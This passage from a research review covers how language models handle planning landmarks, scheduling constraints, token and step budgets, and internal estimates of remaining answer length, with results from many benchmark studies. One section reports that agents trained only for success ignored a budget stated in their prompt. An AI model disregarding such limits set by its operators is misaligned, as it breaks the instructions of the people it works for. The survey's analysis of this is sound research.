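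Guessing accounts for part of the gap. If a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses at the rest, a score of 77 percent on yes-or-no questions means it knows the answers to about 54 percent of them. With four options, the same score means it knows about 69 percent of the answers. After correcting for guessing, the gaps are still large, at about 29 and 45 points.

The open format is easier in one way, because the model needs to name only one landmark and can choose the most obvious. But the model scores nothing for naming a fact that is already true at the start or is part of the goal, even though such facts are landmarks by definition. Huang and colleagues also found that the benchmark's list of non-landmarks includes at least one landmark, so a model may occasionally lose a point for a correct answer.

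To test whether the models encoded information that was missing from their answers, the researchers gave Qwen models candidate answers and trained probes to predict from the activations whether each was valid. The probes were right 88 percent of the time about the effects of actions and 71 percent about reachability, but only about 58 percent about landmarks, and they did no better at identifying actions that can never become possible.

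This is weak evidence that the models lack a representation of landmarks. The average includes models with fewer than a billion parameters, and a linear probe cannot detect information that a network encodes nonlinearly. The models' own answers in this experiment were right only half the time, averaged over tasks, well below the yes-or-no scores in the format comparison, so the activations may not reflect the models' best performance. Huang and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations.

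### Supplying the missing enumeration

A model may fail to name a landmark correctly because it misunderstands the problem, doesn't explore the possibilities, or draws the wrong conclusion from them. Huang and colleagues tried to find out where the failure occurs by giving the model different kinds of help. In one version, they gave it a full list of the facts that can become true. In another, the model wrote a program to explore the possibilities, and a computer ran it. In a third, the model analysed its failures and tried again.

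| Help given | Reachability, Qwen 27B | Landmarks, Qwen 27B | Reachability, Gemma 12B | Landmarks, Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 56.9% | 53.8% | 46.9% | 57.7% |
| Full list of reachable facts | 70.0% | 52.3% | 66.2% | 59.2% |
| Model's own program | 35.4% | 22.3% | 16.9% | 13.1% |
| Analysing failures and retrying | 63.1% | 65.4% | 50.8% | 66.2% |

The list raised reachability scores by 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. Irrelevant text of the same length did not help, and a misleading list lowered the scores sharply. The models could use correct information about what is reachable, but they often could not work it out themselves. Their programs failed mainly because they described or explored the problem incorrectly. Qwen's program gave the right final answer in all 325 cases where it explored the problem correctly.

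The list made almost no difference for landmarks, probably because it does not show which facts every plan must include. It settles reachability questions at once, since a fact missing from the list can never become true. But a fact on the list might be part of every plan or only a few. To tell which, the model would have to consider the problem without that fact and check whether the goal could still be reached. The list gives complete information about what can happen but leaves the bottlenecks to be worked out, much as Richens and colleagues' world models do.

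Huang and colleagues conclude that structural ability depends only on who does the enumerating. Their results for retrying do not fit this well. For Qwen, retrying raised the estimate of structural ability by 0.45 to 0.71, while providing the full list raised it by 0.22 to 0.80. Some of the gain from retrying may come from extra guesses if the procedure reveals that an answer was wrong. Even so, a ready-made list is not the only thing that improves performance on structural questions.

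The study covers open-weight models but not stronger systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It acknowledges that larger models, or models with different training, might behave differently.

### Solving whole problems

A model that cannot list landmarks may still make good plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, asked models to write complete plans for 360 new problems from eight domains without using tools. They checked every plan with a validation program and gave the classical planners 30 minutes per problem.

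| Planner or model | Problems solved | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search, and Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. In the scrambled version, random strings replaced every meaningful name so that models could not rely on what trucks or keys are for. Gemini sometimes recognised a familiar domain anyway, but in each of the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only 1 to 4 fewer problems. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps.

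Each of these plans passes through every landmark of its problem by definition, so, as with agents that walk through doorways, this is no evidence that the model identified any of them. In block-stacking problems, for example, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the towers from scratch. A model can follow this routine without working out what is essential, and in the three-block problem the routine still passes through all five landmarks, including the one that the relaxed method misses.

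Another domain, Spanner, involves a scarce supply. A worker walks along a one-way path towards some loose nuts and picks up spanners on the way, each of which works only once. A worker who arrives with too few cannot go back for more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these problems, while LAMA solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu 30. A planner that ignores what actions use up will treat one spanner as enough for all the nuts, which may explain some of the difference. But a worker can also succeed by picking up every spanner, the habit that misled the agents in the keys game. Any valid plan counted as a success, so the results don't show whether the models estimated how many spanners the job needed or just picked up all of them.

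Performance still depends on the size and type of problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged 97 percent on the older benchmark PlanBench. The block-stacking problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles about topology, GPT-6 Astra solved 82 percent of the easy planning problems and 18 percent of the hard ones. Humans solved nearly all the easy ones.

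Language models can also put knowledge of a problem's structure into code. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) had models write the rules of thumb that guide a search program and compared them with a rule based on counting landmarks. The models' rules sometimes made the search much shorter. In a domain about planetary rovers, the search typically examined about 2 percent as many possibilities as it did with the landmark rule. These comparisons leave out the problems where the landmark rule did better, but they show that a model can capture something as useful as a landmark count without listing landmarks.

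Researchers could adapt the proposed doorway experiment to the delivery problem to test whether a model uses landmarks, without asking it to list them. They could offer the model a small payment to lend out its truck for the day. The model should refuse only if no second truck can deliver the parcel.

### Critical paths and shared resources

Project schedulers usually need to find the steps that limit how soon the work can finish. *Local network growth* (2026) describes the critical path as the longest chain of dependent activities from start to finish. Delaying any activity on this path delays the whole project by the same amount.

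Suppose a bakery is replacing its floor and its oven. Removing the old floor takes 2 days and laying the new one takes 3. The oven takes 4 days to arrive, and fitting it takes 1 day once the floor is ready. The floor work and the fitting form the critical path, so the project takes 6 days, and the oven could arrive a day late without delaying the project. If delivery takes 7 days instead, the project takes 8. Delivery is then on the critical path, and the floor work has 2 days to spare.

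Every job in this project is a landmark because the bakery cannot finish without it, so a list of landmarks would not help the manager find where to save time. The critical path would, because it shows which time constraints have no slack. Those constraints change with the durations of the jobs, even though the list of jobs stays the same.

*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (2024) tested whether language models can work out the shortest time a plan can take with unlimited people and tools, which is the length of the plan's critical path. The model receives a list of the steps with their durations and order.

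The most recent tests come from practitioners. In *Can AI Be Trusted With Schedule Analysis?*, a scheduling specialist asked 15 models about critical paths, spare time and other topics, checked their answers with scheduling software, and found large differences between the models. Zine Eddine, in *AI Scheduling Benchmark Leaderbord*, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a score of 0.892, just behind GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 62 percent, compared with 82 percent for its predecessor at the same high reasoning setting, and dropped markedly on resource allocation problems. Zine Eddine attributes this to less reasoning per question. These scores combine several skills, so they do not show how well models identify critical paths in particular.

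Limited resources make scheduling much harder because two tasks that could otherwise overlap may need the same crew or machine. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) found that strong models were nearly perfect when only the order of tasks mattered, but their performance collapsed when they also had to deal with downtime, time windows and tasks that could not overlap. Jain and Wetter attribute the failures to interactions between these constraints rather than to the length of the task chains.

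Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, found a similar weakness in a newer model. They asked 13 models for complete schedules, without tools and at default settings. On projects where activities share limited resources, GPT-5.5 produced a schedule that broke no rules in 57 percent of easy cases, 23 percent of medium ones and 4 percent of hard ones. On factory problems where each operation needs one machine to itself, it did so in at least 96 percent of cases at every level of difficulty.

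In standard shared-resource projects like these, no activity needs more than the total supply, so running the activities one at a time in a permitted order always gives a valid but slow schedule. The models were trying to finish early, so they had to overlap activities while keeping track of what each one was using. GPT-5.5 rarely satisfied both the ordering and resource constraints on the hard projects, and its failures may include mistakes about order as well as resources.

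## Do language model agents keep track of a limited budget?

The models that wrote complete schedules could read every limit before they started, but an agent that works step by step needs budget awareness, which means knowing how much is left, estimating how much the task still needs, and changing course when the two do not match. A baker could fail at the first by never weighing the flour, at the second by underestimating the day's orders, and at the third by seeing that three more loaves need 6 kg of flour when only 4 kg is left and starting them anyway.

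In most experiments with language model agents, software supplies the first ability by counting the remaining steps, tokens or money, and the prompt usually reports the count. These experiments therefore provide more evidence about the other two abilities.

### Estimating what a task still needs

*BAGEN* tests estimation by replaying finished runs. A model first carries out a task while the researchers record how many tokens it uses in each turn. They then show the same model the start of its own run, the number of tokens it has used so far, and the total allowed. The model must give a lower and an upper bound on the tokens it still needs, or answer that it can no longer finish within the limit. The researchers repeat the question at every turn except the last, or at a sample of turns in long coding runs. Because they ask after the run is finished, the tokens used for estimating do not count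 toward the task's total.

If the run went on to succeed, an interval scores points only when it contains the true remaining cost R, and narrower intervals score more:

score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R, with a minimum of 0

If a run needs another 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. An estimate of 500 to 1,500 also contains the true value, but it scores 0 because the range is as wide as that value.

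This test covered five models in use in early 2026 and four settings: solving Sokoban puzzles, answering questions that need several searches, repairing real software, and managing a warehouse. The models that performed best were not always the best at estimating, for example in software repair.

| Model | Repairs completed | Feasibility score | Intervals containing the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
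| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% |

The feasibility score is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "can finish" and "cannot finish". Opus completed the most repairs, and Gemini judged feasibility best. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most accurate intervals but ranked fourth on repairs.

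*BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, but it defines estimation as interval accuracy in one place and as feasibility judgements in another. The warehouse setting has no success rate, so only 15 model-setting pairs can be compared. Across these pairs, the published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and interval accuracy. Nearly all of this correlation comes from Qwen3 235B, which generally did badly at both. Among the other four models, the correlation is close to zero.

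In all 20 pairings, models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, and within a setting the weaker models tended to give more optimistic estimates. On runs that eventually failed, models still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth.

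The agents' estimates changed during a run but did not reliably improve. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher across all turns than on the first turn alone, while Qwen's score on software repair was 12.5 points lower.

Even these flawed estimates could save money. The researchers calculated that automatically stopping each run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved 28 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs with Opus and 64 percent with GPT-5.2 Instant, with the other models in between. Overall success would have dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings this large are possible despite late recognition because a single "impossible" ends a run, and long runs give a model many chances to produce one. The savings were largest in the warehouse and in software repair, and close to zero in the short search tasks.

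In this calculation, though, an outside program stops the agents. The models produced their estimates after the runs ended, so the estimates could not affect what the agents did. The experiment measures the second of the three abilities but does not test the third.

### A warehouse with three budgets

Tokens are a simple resource because an agent only uses them up, whereas the warehouse task has several resources that affect one another. The agent runs a company that orders electronics from factories, ships them by sea or air, and sells them to five retailers over about five months. It starts with $500,000 and no stock, and customers pay 30 days after delivery. The weekly demand figures come from a real distributor's records.

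A run uses up time, money, and storage. The researchers measure storage in item-weeks (one item stored for one week). Holding more stock can raise sales, but it fills the warehouse. Borrowing brings in cash now but requires repayments later.

The agents managed the company without any of these limits. Afterwards, the researchers gave each recorded run a target for its final cash and a limit on each resource. They set these numbers so that half the runs met all their conditions. The model then had to judge from part of a run whether the run would meet its conditions and, if so, estimate how much more of each resource it would use.

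After the first turn, Opus and Sonnet each had a feasibility score of 33.3 percent, which is what a model would score on an evenly split set by giving the same verdict every time. Averaged over all turns, the five models scored between 61 and 67 percent. Some of this improvement may have been easy, because if a run is going to exceed a limit, the figures the model can see eventually show that it has.

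The researchers also compared the models with simple extrapolation, which assumes that a run will go on using a resource at its average rate so far. If C is the amount used in the first k of T turns, the remaining use is

(C / k) × T − C

A run that has used 30,000 item-weeks in 3 of 11 turns would need another 80,000 if it continued at the same average rate. The models' estimates for storage were better than this kind of extrapolation in most comparisons, especially early in a run. The company starts with empty shelves, so early use is probably a poor guide to later use, and a model can take account of orders that haven't arrived yet. For money, extrapolation often did about as well as the models.

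Whether agents actually conserve cash and stock when the limits apply is a separate question, which longer business simulations address.

### Was the ability already there?

*BAGEN* also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to make these estimates on Sokoban levels with one box. The model's feasibility judgements were right 25.5 percent of the time before training and about 90 percent of the time after fine-tuning on 794 examples with correct answers. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn how to express it.

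The test set makes part of this explanation plausible. Half of its 380 cases were feasible, so a model that always gave the same verdict would have scored 50 percent. The untrained model scored half that, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. A few hundred training examples could easily correct this.

But learning the format would only bring the score to about 50 percent. To reach 90 percent, a model has to tell feasible cases from infeasible ones, and it could have learned to do so from the training examples alone. For instance, a level with one box should not take long, so a run that has already used many tokens has probably gone wrong. A model could learn that rule from 794 examples without any prior sense of how many tokens it needs.

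If training had uncovered a general ability, it should have helped with other tasks. In three transfer tests with small models, training on Sokoban or on search questions carried over poorly to the other task. The models earned only 17 to 36 percent as much reward there as on the task they trained on, and their feasibility judgements were right 41 to 50 percent of the time. The models could still have had a latent ability specific to Sokoban before training. The untrained model's activations would be better evidence, and researchers have looked there for internal estimates of remaining length.

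Intervals improved less than verdicts. On Sokoban, the untrained model's intervals contained the true cost 10.5 percent of the time. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised this to 47 percent, and the middle of the interval was typically off by 28 percent. After similar training, the same model reached 57 percent on search questions and 79 percent on warehouse costs. A model can also raise its coverage by giving wider intervals, but these soon become too wide to be useful. Training with a margin of 1,000 tokens on either side produced intervals that were right more than 90 percent of the time, but the total budget in that task was only 2,500 tokens.

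Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed. The reward was up to 1.8 for a tight, correct interval and 0.2 for a correct "impossible", but the model ended up answering "impossible" every time or giving answers in an invalid format. Although the reward directly targeted estimation, the model almost never produced a good estimate to reinforce.

### Showing agents what is left

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web search agents separate limits on searches and page visits. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that take persistent research, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question under a limit of 30 and 14.2 under a limit of 100. The agent was not told how many searches it had left, so it had no reason to behave differently until it ran out.

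Liu and colleagues then added Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain after every tool response. They tested it on web search, customer service conversations and software repair, mostly with models from 2025. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Model | Limit on calls | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 per tool | 9.7 | 10.7 |
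| Web search | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 per tool | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 in total | 47.8 | 55.5 |
| Customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 in total | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Software repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 in total | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| Software repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 in total | 63.0 | 70.0 |

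With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as it had with no tracker and a limit of 100. It made 40 percent fewer searches and cost 31 percent less.

The tracker helped most where the limit was tight. The largest gain was in software repair with a limit of 50 calls. Agents averaged about 46 calls there with or without the tracker, so it changed how they used their calls more than how many they used. It probably helped because an agent that can't see how many calls remain may still be investigating a fault when they run out, instead of finishing the repair.

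At a limit of 100, the tracker improved web search by showing Gemini 2.5 Pro that it had budget left, which encouraged it to keep going, rather than by making it thriftier. Without the tracker, the model never reached the limit and tended to stop early, either with a plausible answer or because it was stuck.

Budget Tracker shows the agent a counter of its remaining budget, but its prompt also includes rules for each budget level. For example, with at least 70 percent left, the agent should try three to five different searches at once, and with 10 to 30 percent left, it should make one focused search. A model could adapt by following these rules without working out what scarcity implies. The main experiments do not separate the effect of the counter from the effect of the rules.

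Models can respond to prices as well as to counts. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a total budget of 50 and tools that cost between 5 and 50 per call. When the prompt included prices and spending so far, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within budget on 67 percent of tasks, up from 35 percent without cost information. GPT-5 nano's share rose from 25 to 88 percent, and the average price of the tools it called fell from 27.8 to 20.1.

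An agent can stay within its budget and still use it poorly. When GPT-5 nano was given cost information, it solved only 59 percent of the tasks it had enough money to solve. The figure rose to 93 percent when a separate program simulated the likely cost of each plan and blocked those that were too expensive. The model evidently had the skills to solve most of these tasks within budget, but it often gave up too soon or chose an approach that used up the money.

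Telling an agent its budget also helps little if the agent has no way to economise. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, told a search agent how much room it had left in this window but gave it no way to shorten its notes, the agent's scores hardly changed.

### Rewarding success within the limit

In those display experiments, only the search agent that couldn't shorten its notes had further training for its task, so the results for the other agents can't show what agents learn from reward. The most direct test of that is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital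 tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps.

The researchers trained separate agents for budgets of steps, API calls and tokens. A step is one block of code, which can contain several API calls (requests to an app), so an agent can save steps by batching calls. For each attempt, the researchers drew a budget at random from six values. The larger model's step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. In the prompt, they gave the agent its budget, instructed it to stay strictly within that budget, and reported what remained after every step.

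All the agents received the same information about their budgets, but their rewards differed. One group received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing, regardless of how much they spent. A second group had a reward called Gate, which is 1 only if the agent completes the task within its budget.

Training compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and makes an attempt's actions more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose the budget is 10 steps and six of the eight attempts succeed, but only two of them within 10 steps. If every success earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.75 and all six successes are 0.25 above it, so training reinforces the slow ones as much as the quick ones. Gate rewards only the two quick successes, which lowers the average to 0.25. The quick successes are then 0.75 above the average,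 and the four slow ones are 0.25 below it.

The agents rewarded for success alone spent more on harder tasks, but they spent about the same regardless of the budget in the prompt. Under step budgets, the larger model made about one API call per step at every limit. With Gate, it made about 1.9 calls per step with a 10-step limit and about 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-step limit. These averages cover only the runs that finished within budget.

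Training for success alone seems to have made the agent less efficient with its steps. At a limit of 15, the untrained model averaged 1.45 API calls per step, compared with 1.03 after this training. The task instructions recommend writing small pieces of code and checking that each one works, which conflicts with batching several calls into one step. If extra steps aren't penalized, working cautiously is the better policy.

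The agents did not discover batching on their own either. Their prompt includes the rule that a block uses one step however many calls it contains, and an instruction to combine calls that do not depend on each other. The agents learned from Gate when to follow this advice. The researchers did not test a prompt without the advice.

### How far the skill carries over

With the stronger budget-based rewards, including Gate, the larger model kept its advantage even at limits of 4 and 36 steps, well outside its training range. The advantage also carried over to AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and to ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal assistant work with email, calendars and contacts. The agents had no training on ASTRA, where they faced limits of 2 to 14 steps. This is real transfer, although the researchers adapted ASTRA to the same coding interface and kept the same advice about batching.

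The agents adapted less when the budget limited API calls. They made many more calls on hard tasks than on easy ones, but the stated limit had comparatively little effect on the number of calls. Batching calls into one step does not help, because each call still counts toward the budget. To save calls, an agent has to work out what information it can do without, and this is probably harder than packing the same calls into fewer steps.

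One example from the gridworld BabyAI shows all three abilities together. The agent had 7 turns to open two doors, and each turn could contain several moves. It planned a route, estimated that it would need at most 5 turns, and compared this with the limit. It then sent the seven moves to the second door as a single block and finished in 4 turns. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it does not show how often agents reason this way.

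### Other ways to charge for overspending

The study compares ten budget-based rewards across eight experiments. The table lists seven of the rewards and shows how far each one's rate of success within budget fell, on average, below the best rate any of the ten achieved at the same budget.

| Reward | What happens when the agent overspends | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | It pays a learned price, plus a penalty for the amount | 2.9 |
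| Gate | It earns nothing | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | It pays for all spending, starting with the first step | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | It pays a penalty that rises smoothly with the amount | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | It earns −1, even if it completes the task | 6.0 |
| Trunc | The run stops at the limit | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | It pays a penalty in proportion to the amount | 14.0 |

Gate-Neg was generally the best at keeping agents within budget, but its agents completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. During training, Dual raises the penalty for exceeding a given budget when more than 5 percent of runs exceed it and lowers the penalty when fewer do. This penalty resembles a shadow price, but the training program calculates it, and the agent never sees it.

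Small differences in this ranking mean little. Most of the comparisons come from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated Linear-Mag, the results at some budgets differed by about 10 points. Still, Gate, one of the simplest rewards, did almost as well as Dual, so agents did not need a finely graded penalty to learn to use their budget sparingly.

### A budget that made no difference

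In this experiment, the agents trained only to succeed faced no scarcity. They could keep taking steps after the displayed budget reached zero, and because the researchers did not discount rewards, a slow success received the same reward as a quick one. The results therefore do not show that agents trained only to succeed fail to learn about scarcity.

The larger model's one real limit was a cutoff at 40 steps, and its attempts nearly always ended sooner. The researchers had based the six budgets on how many steps the success-only agent used, setting the highest at 29 steps, which covered 90 percent of its runs. The agent disobeyed the prompt by ignoring the stated budget, but it lost no reward.

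These agents belong under degree of targeting (a), no incentive, except that they were also shown the limit. Their behaviour is good evidence that showing an agent a limit, and even telling the agent to respect it, is not enough if training never makes the limit matter, but it is not evidence about limits that do matter. The agents that kept collecting useless keys differ because their detours did reduce their reward, though only slightly.

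Gate is harder to classify. It builds the budget into the reward, but it gives the same reward that a real shortage would. For example, a delivery truck that needs more fuel than it has fails to deliver, even without a separate penalty for exceeding its fuel budget.

Trunc is even closer to a real shortage. It rewards only success, but the run ends when the budget is gone. This is degree (c), a displayed limit with natural consequences. Agents trained with Trunc had a larger average gap than those trained with Gate, although both reward essentially the same outcome. The researchers' explanation is that Gate lets an attempt continue past the limit, so training can discourage the extra steps, while Trunc removes those steps from the data. How an agent experiences a shortage may therefore affect how well it learns to avoid one. These averages compare the budget-based rewards only with one another,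 so they do not measure how much Trunc improves on training with a reward for success alone.

Wu and colleagues applied the same rule as Gate to context space, in an agent that could summarise some or all of its notes. The agent earned its normal score if its notes always fitted in the context window and nothing if they ever overflowed. On sets of 32 questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 out of 32 before training and 2.9 after. The trained agent scored lower when it wasn't shown how much space remained, so it was using that information.

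The order of training also mattered, and agents did best when the limit tightened gradually from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens. A fixed limit of 8,000 worked well on pairs of questions but poorly on longer sets, and a limit that switched at random between the two sizes gave the worst results overall. This differs from the games with keys and shields, where agents learned to respond to scarcity when it varied during training. The language model agent may have needed to become competent under a loose limit before it could learn from a tight one.

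A closer test of spontaneous learning would keep Trunc's cutoff but remove the counter and the advice. The hidden limit would have to depend on something visible, such as which app the agent is using, because the agent couldn't track a limit that changed at random. If the agent came to batch more calls in the apps with tight limits, it would have learned to do so from success and failure alone.

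## What do language models represent internally about how much remains?

*BAGEN* tested the estimates models give when asked how many more tokens they need. A model's activations might contain an estimate that it never states, and researchers can use probes to look for one while the model works on an ordinary task.

### The length of an answer

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. They ran versions of Llama, Olmo and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of prompts. Five sets contained ordinary questions, such as maths problems and trivia. In the other two, the model had to count up to a given number or down from it, so the prompt fixed the length of the answer.

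The first probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the total length of the response. On the natural-language sets, its error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the median. Some error is unavoidable because the model chooses its words partly at random. When Llama answered each problem ten times, the lengths differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average. A simple statistical model that used only the length and wording of the prompt achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

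The second probe made a new estimate after every token. The researchers compared these estimates with the one made at the end of the prompt, minus the number of tokens written since. The table shows the average errors for Llama, in tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Counting down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining length | 70.2 | 172.5 | 61.1 | 117.8 |
| Prompt-end estimate, counted down | 44.0 | 123.3 | 60.9 | 4.8 |
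| Fresh estimate at every token | 36.6 | 123.6 | 50.1 | 4.4 |

The fresh estimates beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and prompt set, and beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them. In those 13, the activations gained information about the remaining length as the answer went on.

A probe can also compute an answer that the model never computes. A linear probe has little capacity for this, but it can combine clues such as the topic and the stage of the solution. As a control, Merzouk and colleagues trained identical probes on shuffled labels. On GSM8K, these probes were off by about 67 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on the correct labels in the same run.

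Probes trained on natural language transferred to other prompt sets more often than probes trained on counting. They beat the median of a different set in 29 of 44 tests, while the counting probes did so in only 2 of 28, both from counting up to counting down. The researchers suggest that a probe trained on counting can rely on anything in the activations that tracks the number in the prompt, which doesn't help predict the length of a maths solution. So a probe may be very accurate on one set of prompts without having found a general representation of length.

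The only check on a larger model used Qwen3 32B on GSM8K, with a single training run. The probe's error was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for predicting the median, so the information is present at that size too.

### Changes of course and changes of length

If a model finds a mistake in its work, it has more left to write than it did a moment earlier. Merzouk and colleagues looked for this effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which wrote "Wait" 55 times in its answers to GSM8K problems. The probe's estimate of the number of tokens remaining rose by about 73 on average at these points and fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere.

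But the probe reads every layer, including the first, which contains little more than the current token. "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of text, so the probe could have learned to add about 73 tokens whenever it sees the word. A better test would compare the probe's predictions at a "Wait" that starts a long correction with its predictions at one that doesn't.

The researchers also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24 while the model answered GSM8K problems. The average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the strength and sign of the addition, compared with 227 with nothing added. Results at layers 8 and 16 were erratic, and at layer 8 one addition meant to lengthen answers shortened them. The researchers did not try random directions for comparison or check whether the answers stayed correct. The experiment shows that adding the direction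 can change an answer's length, but the model may not normally use it to decide when to stop.

### Need without scarcity

The models in these experiments had nothing to ration. The software cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, but the prompts did not mention this limit, and the researchers excluded answers that reached it, including about a third of Llama's answers on the set with the longest reasoning. The probe estimates how much of the answer the model has yet to write, which contains no information about how much of a limited resource is left.

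Predicted length is imperfect even as an estimate of how much text a task requires, because a model may write far more than that. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) found in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model kept at least 95 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K when they stopped its reasoning after 256 tokens.

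A representation of scarcity would have to combine the need with the limit, so it should change when the limit changes and the task stays the same. Oladri and colleagues came closer to this by testing whether probes could predict which of the model's attempts at 200 olympiad-level maths problems would finish within 10,000 tokens. In the run they probed, 38 percent of the attempts did not finish within that limit.

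The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attempt that finishes than to one that doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5. Probes on activations from the first 50 to 300 tokens scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Predictions from visible features, such as repeated phrases, scored between 0.53 and 0.60, and the average difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). The researchers also replaced any score below 0.5 with one equally far above it, which makes a weak signal look slightly stronger. These models sometimes get stuck in loops, so the probes may be picking up early signs of looping, which would not require the model to represent the limit.

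### Room left on a line

The clearest case of a language model tracking a real limit comes from a simple task, predicting where lines break in fixed-width text. Many documents in a model's training data are formatted this way. To predict a break, the model has to work out how much room is left on the line and whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

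Researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The text didn't include the width, but by the third line the model predicted the line breaks well. Its activations represent the number of characters so far on the current line and the width of earlier lines. Several attention heads, the parts of a network that draw information from earlier tokens, compare the two. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but others are sensitive to different ranges, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant values. Later layers combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the word the model is about to write, and some features become active only when that word is too long to fit.

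Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this with interventions. When they removed the part of the activations that represents the number of characters remaining, the model's predictions got worse mainly where a line break was due. In one prompt, the next word needed ten characters. Replacing the activations for the true number of characters remaining with the average activations for other numbers changed whether the model broke the line.

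This is a small-scale version of budget awareness, since the model compares what is left with what the next step needs and acts on the result. It learned to do so during pretraining, which rewards correct predictions of the next token and never requires the model to output a character count. That is close to rewarding success alone, though with feedback at the end of every line. But the resource is easy to manage. A new line restores all the space without penalty, so the model never has to save space for later or choose which words to spend it on.

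The researchers had first tried probing without a detailed map of the model's features. They made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, and that includes the landmark probes that did little better than chance.

### The map, the goal and the next moves

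An agent has to plan further ahead than a text-wrapping model, which has only one step to consider. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the researchers probed the model before and after it reasoned about each move.

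| Information | How well probes recovered it |
|---|---|
| What is on each square | About 70 to 75 percent of squares before reasoning, 60 percent after |
| Positions of the agent and the goal | Within 2 squares on average, before reasoning |
| Steps left to the goal | Off by about 3 steps, before or after reasoning |
| Next move | 42 percent before reasoning, 66 percent after |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7 percent before reasoning |

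Random guessing would get the next move right 25 percent of the time and all five moves about 0.1 percent of the time. After reasoning, the model may already have written its chosen move, so a probe could read it back. The researchers tried probes of different sizes to check whether the probe for moves was itself solving the maze. A larger probe should be better at solving mazes, but after reasoning the two-layer probe did better than the four-layer one.

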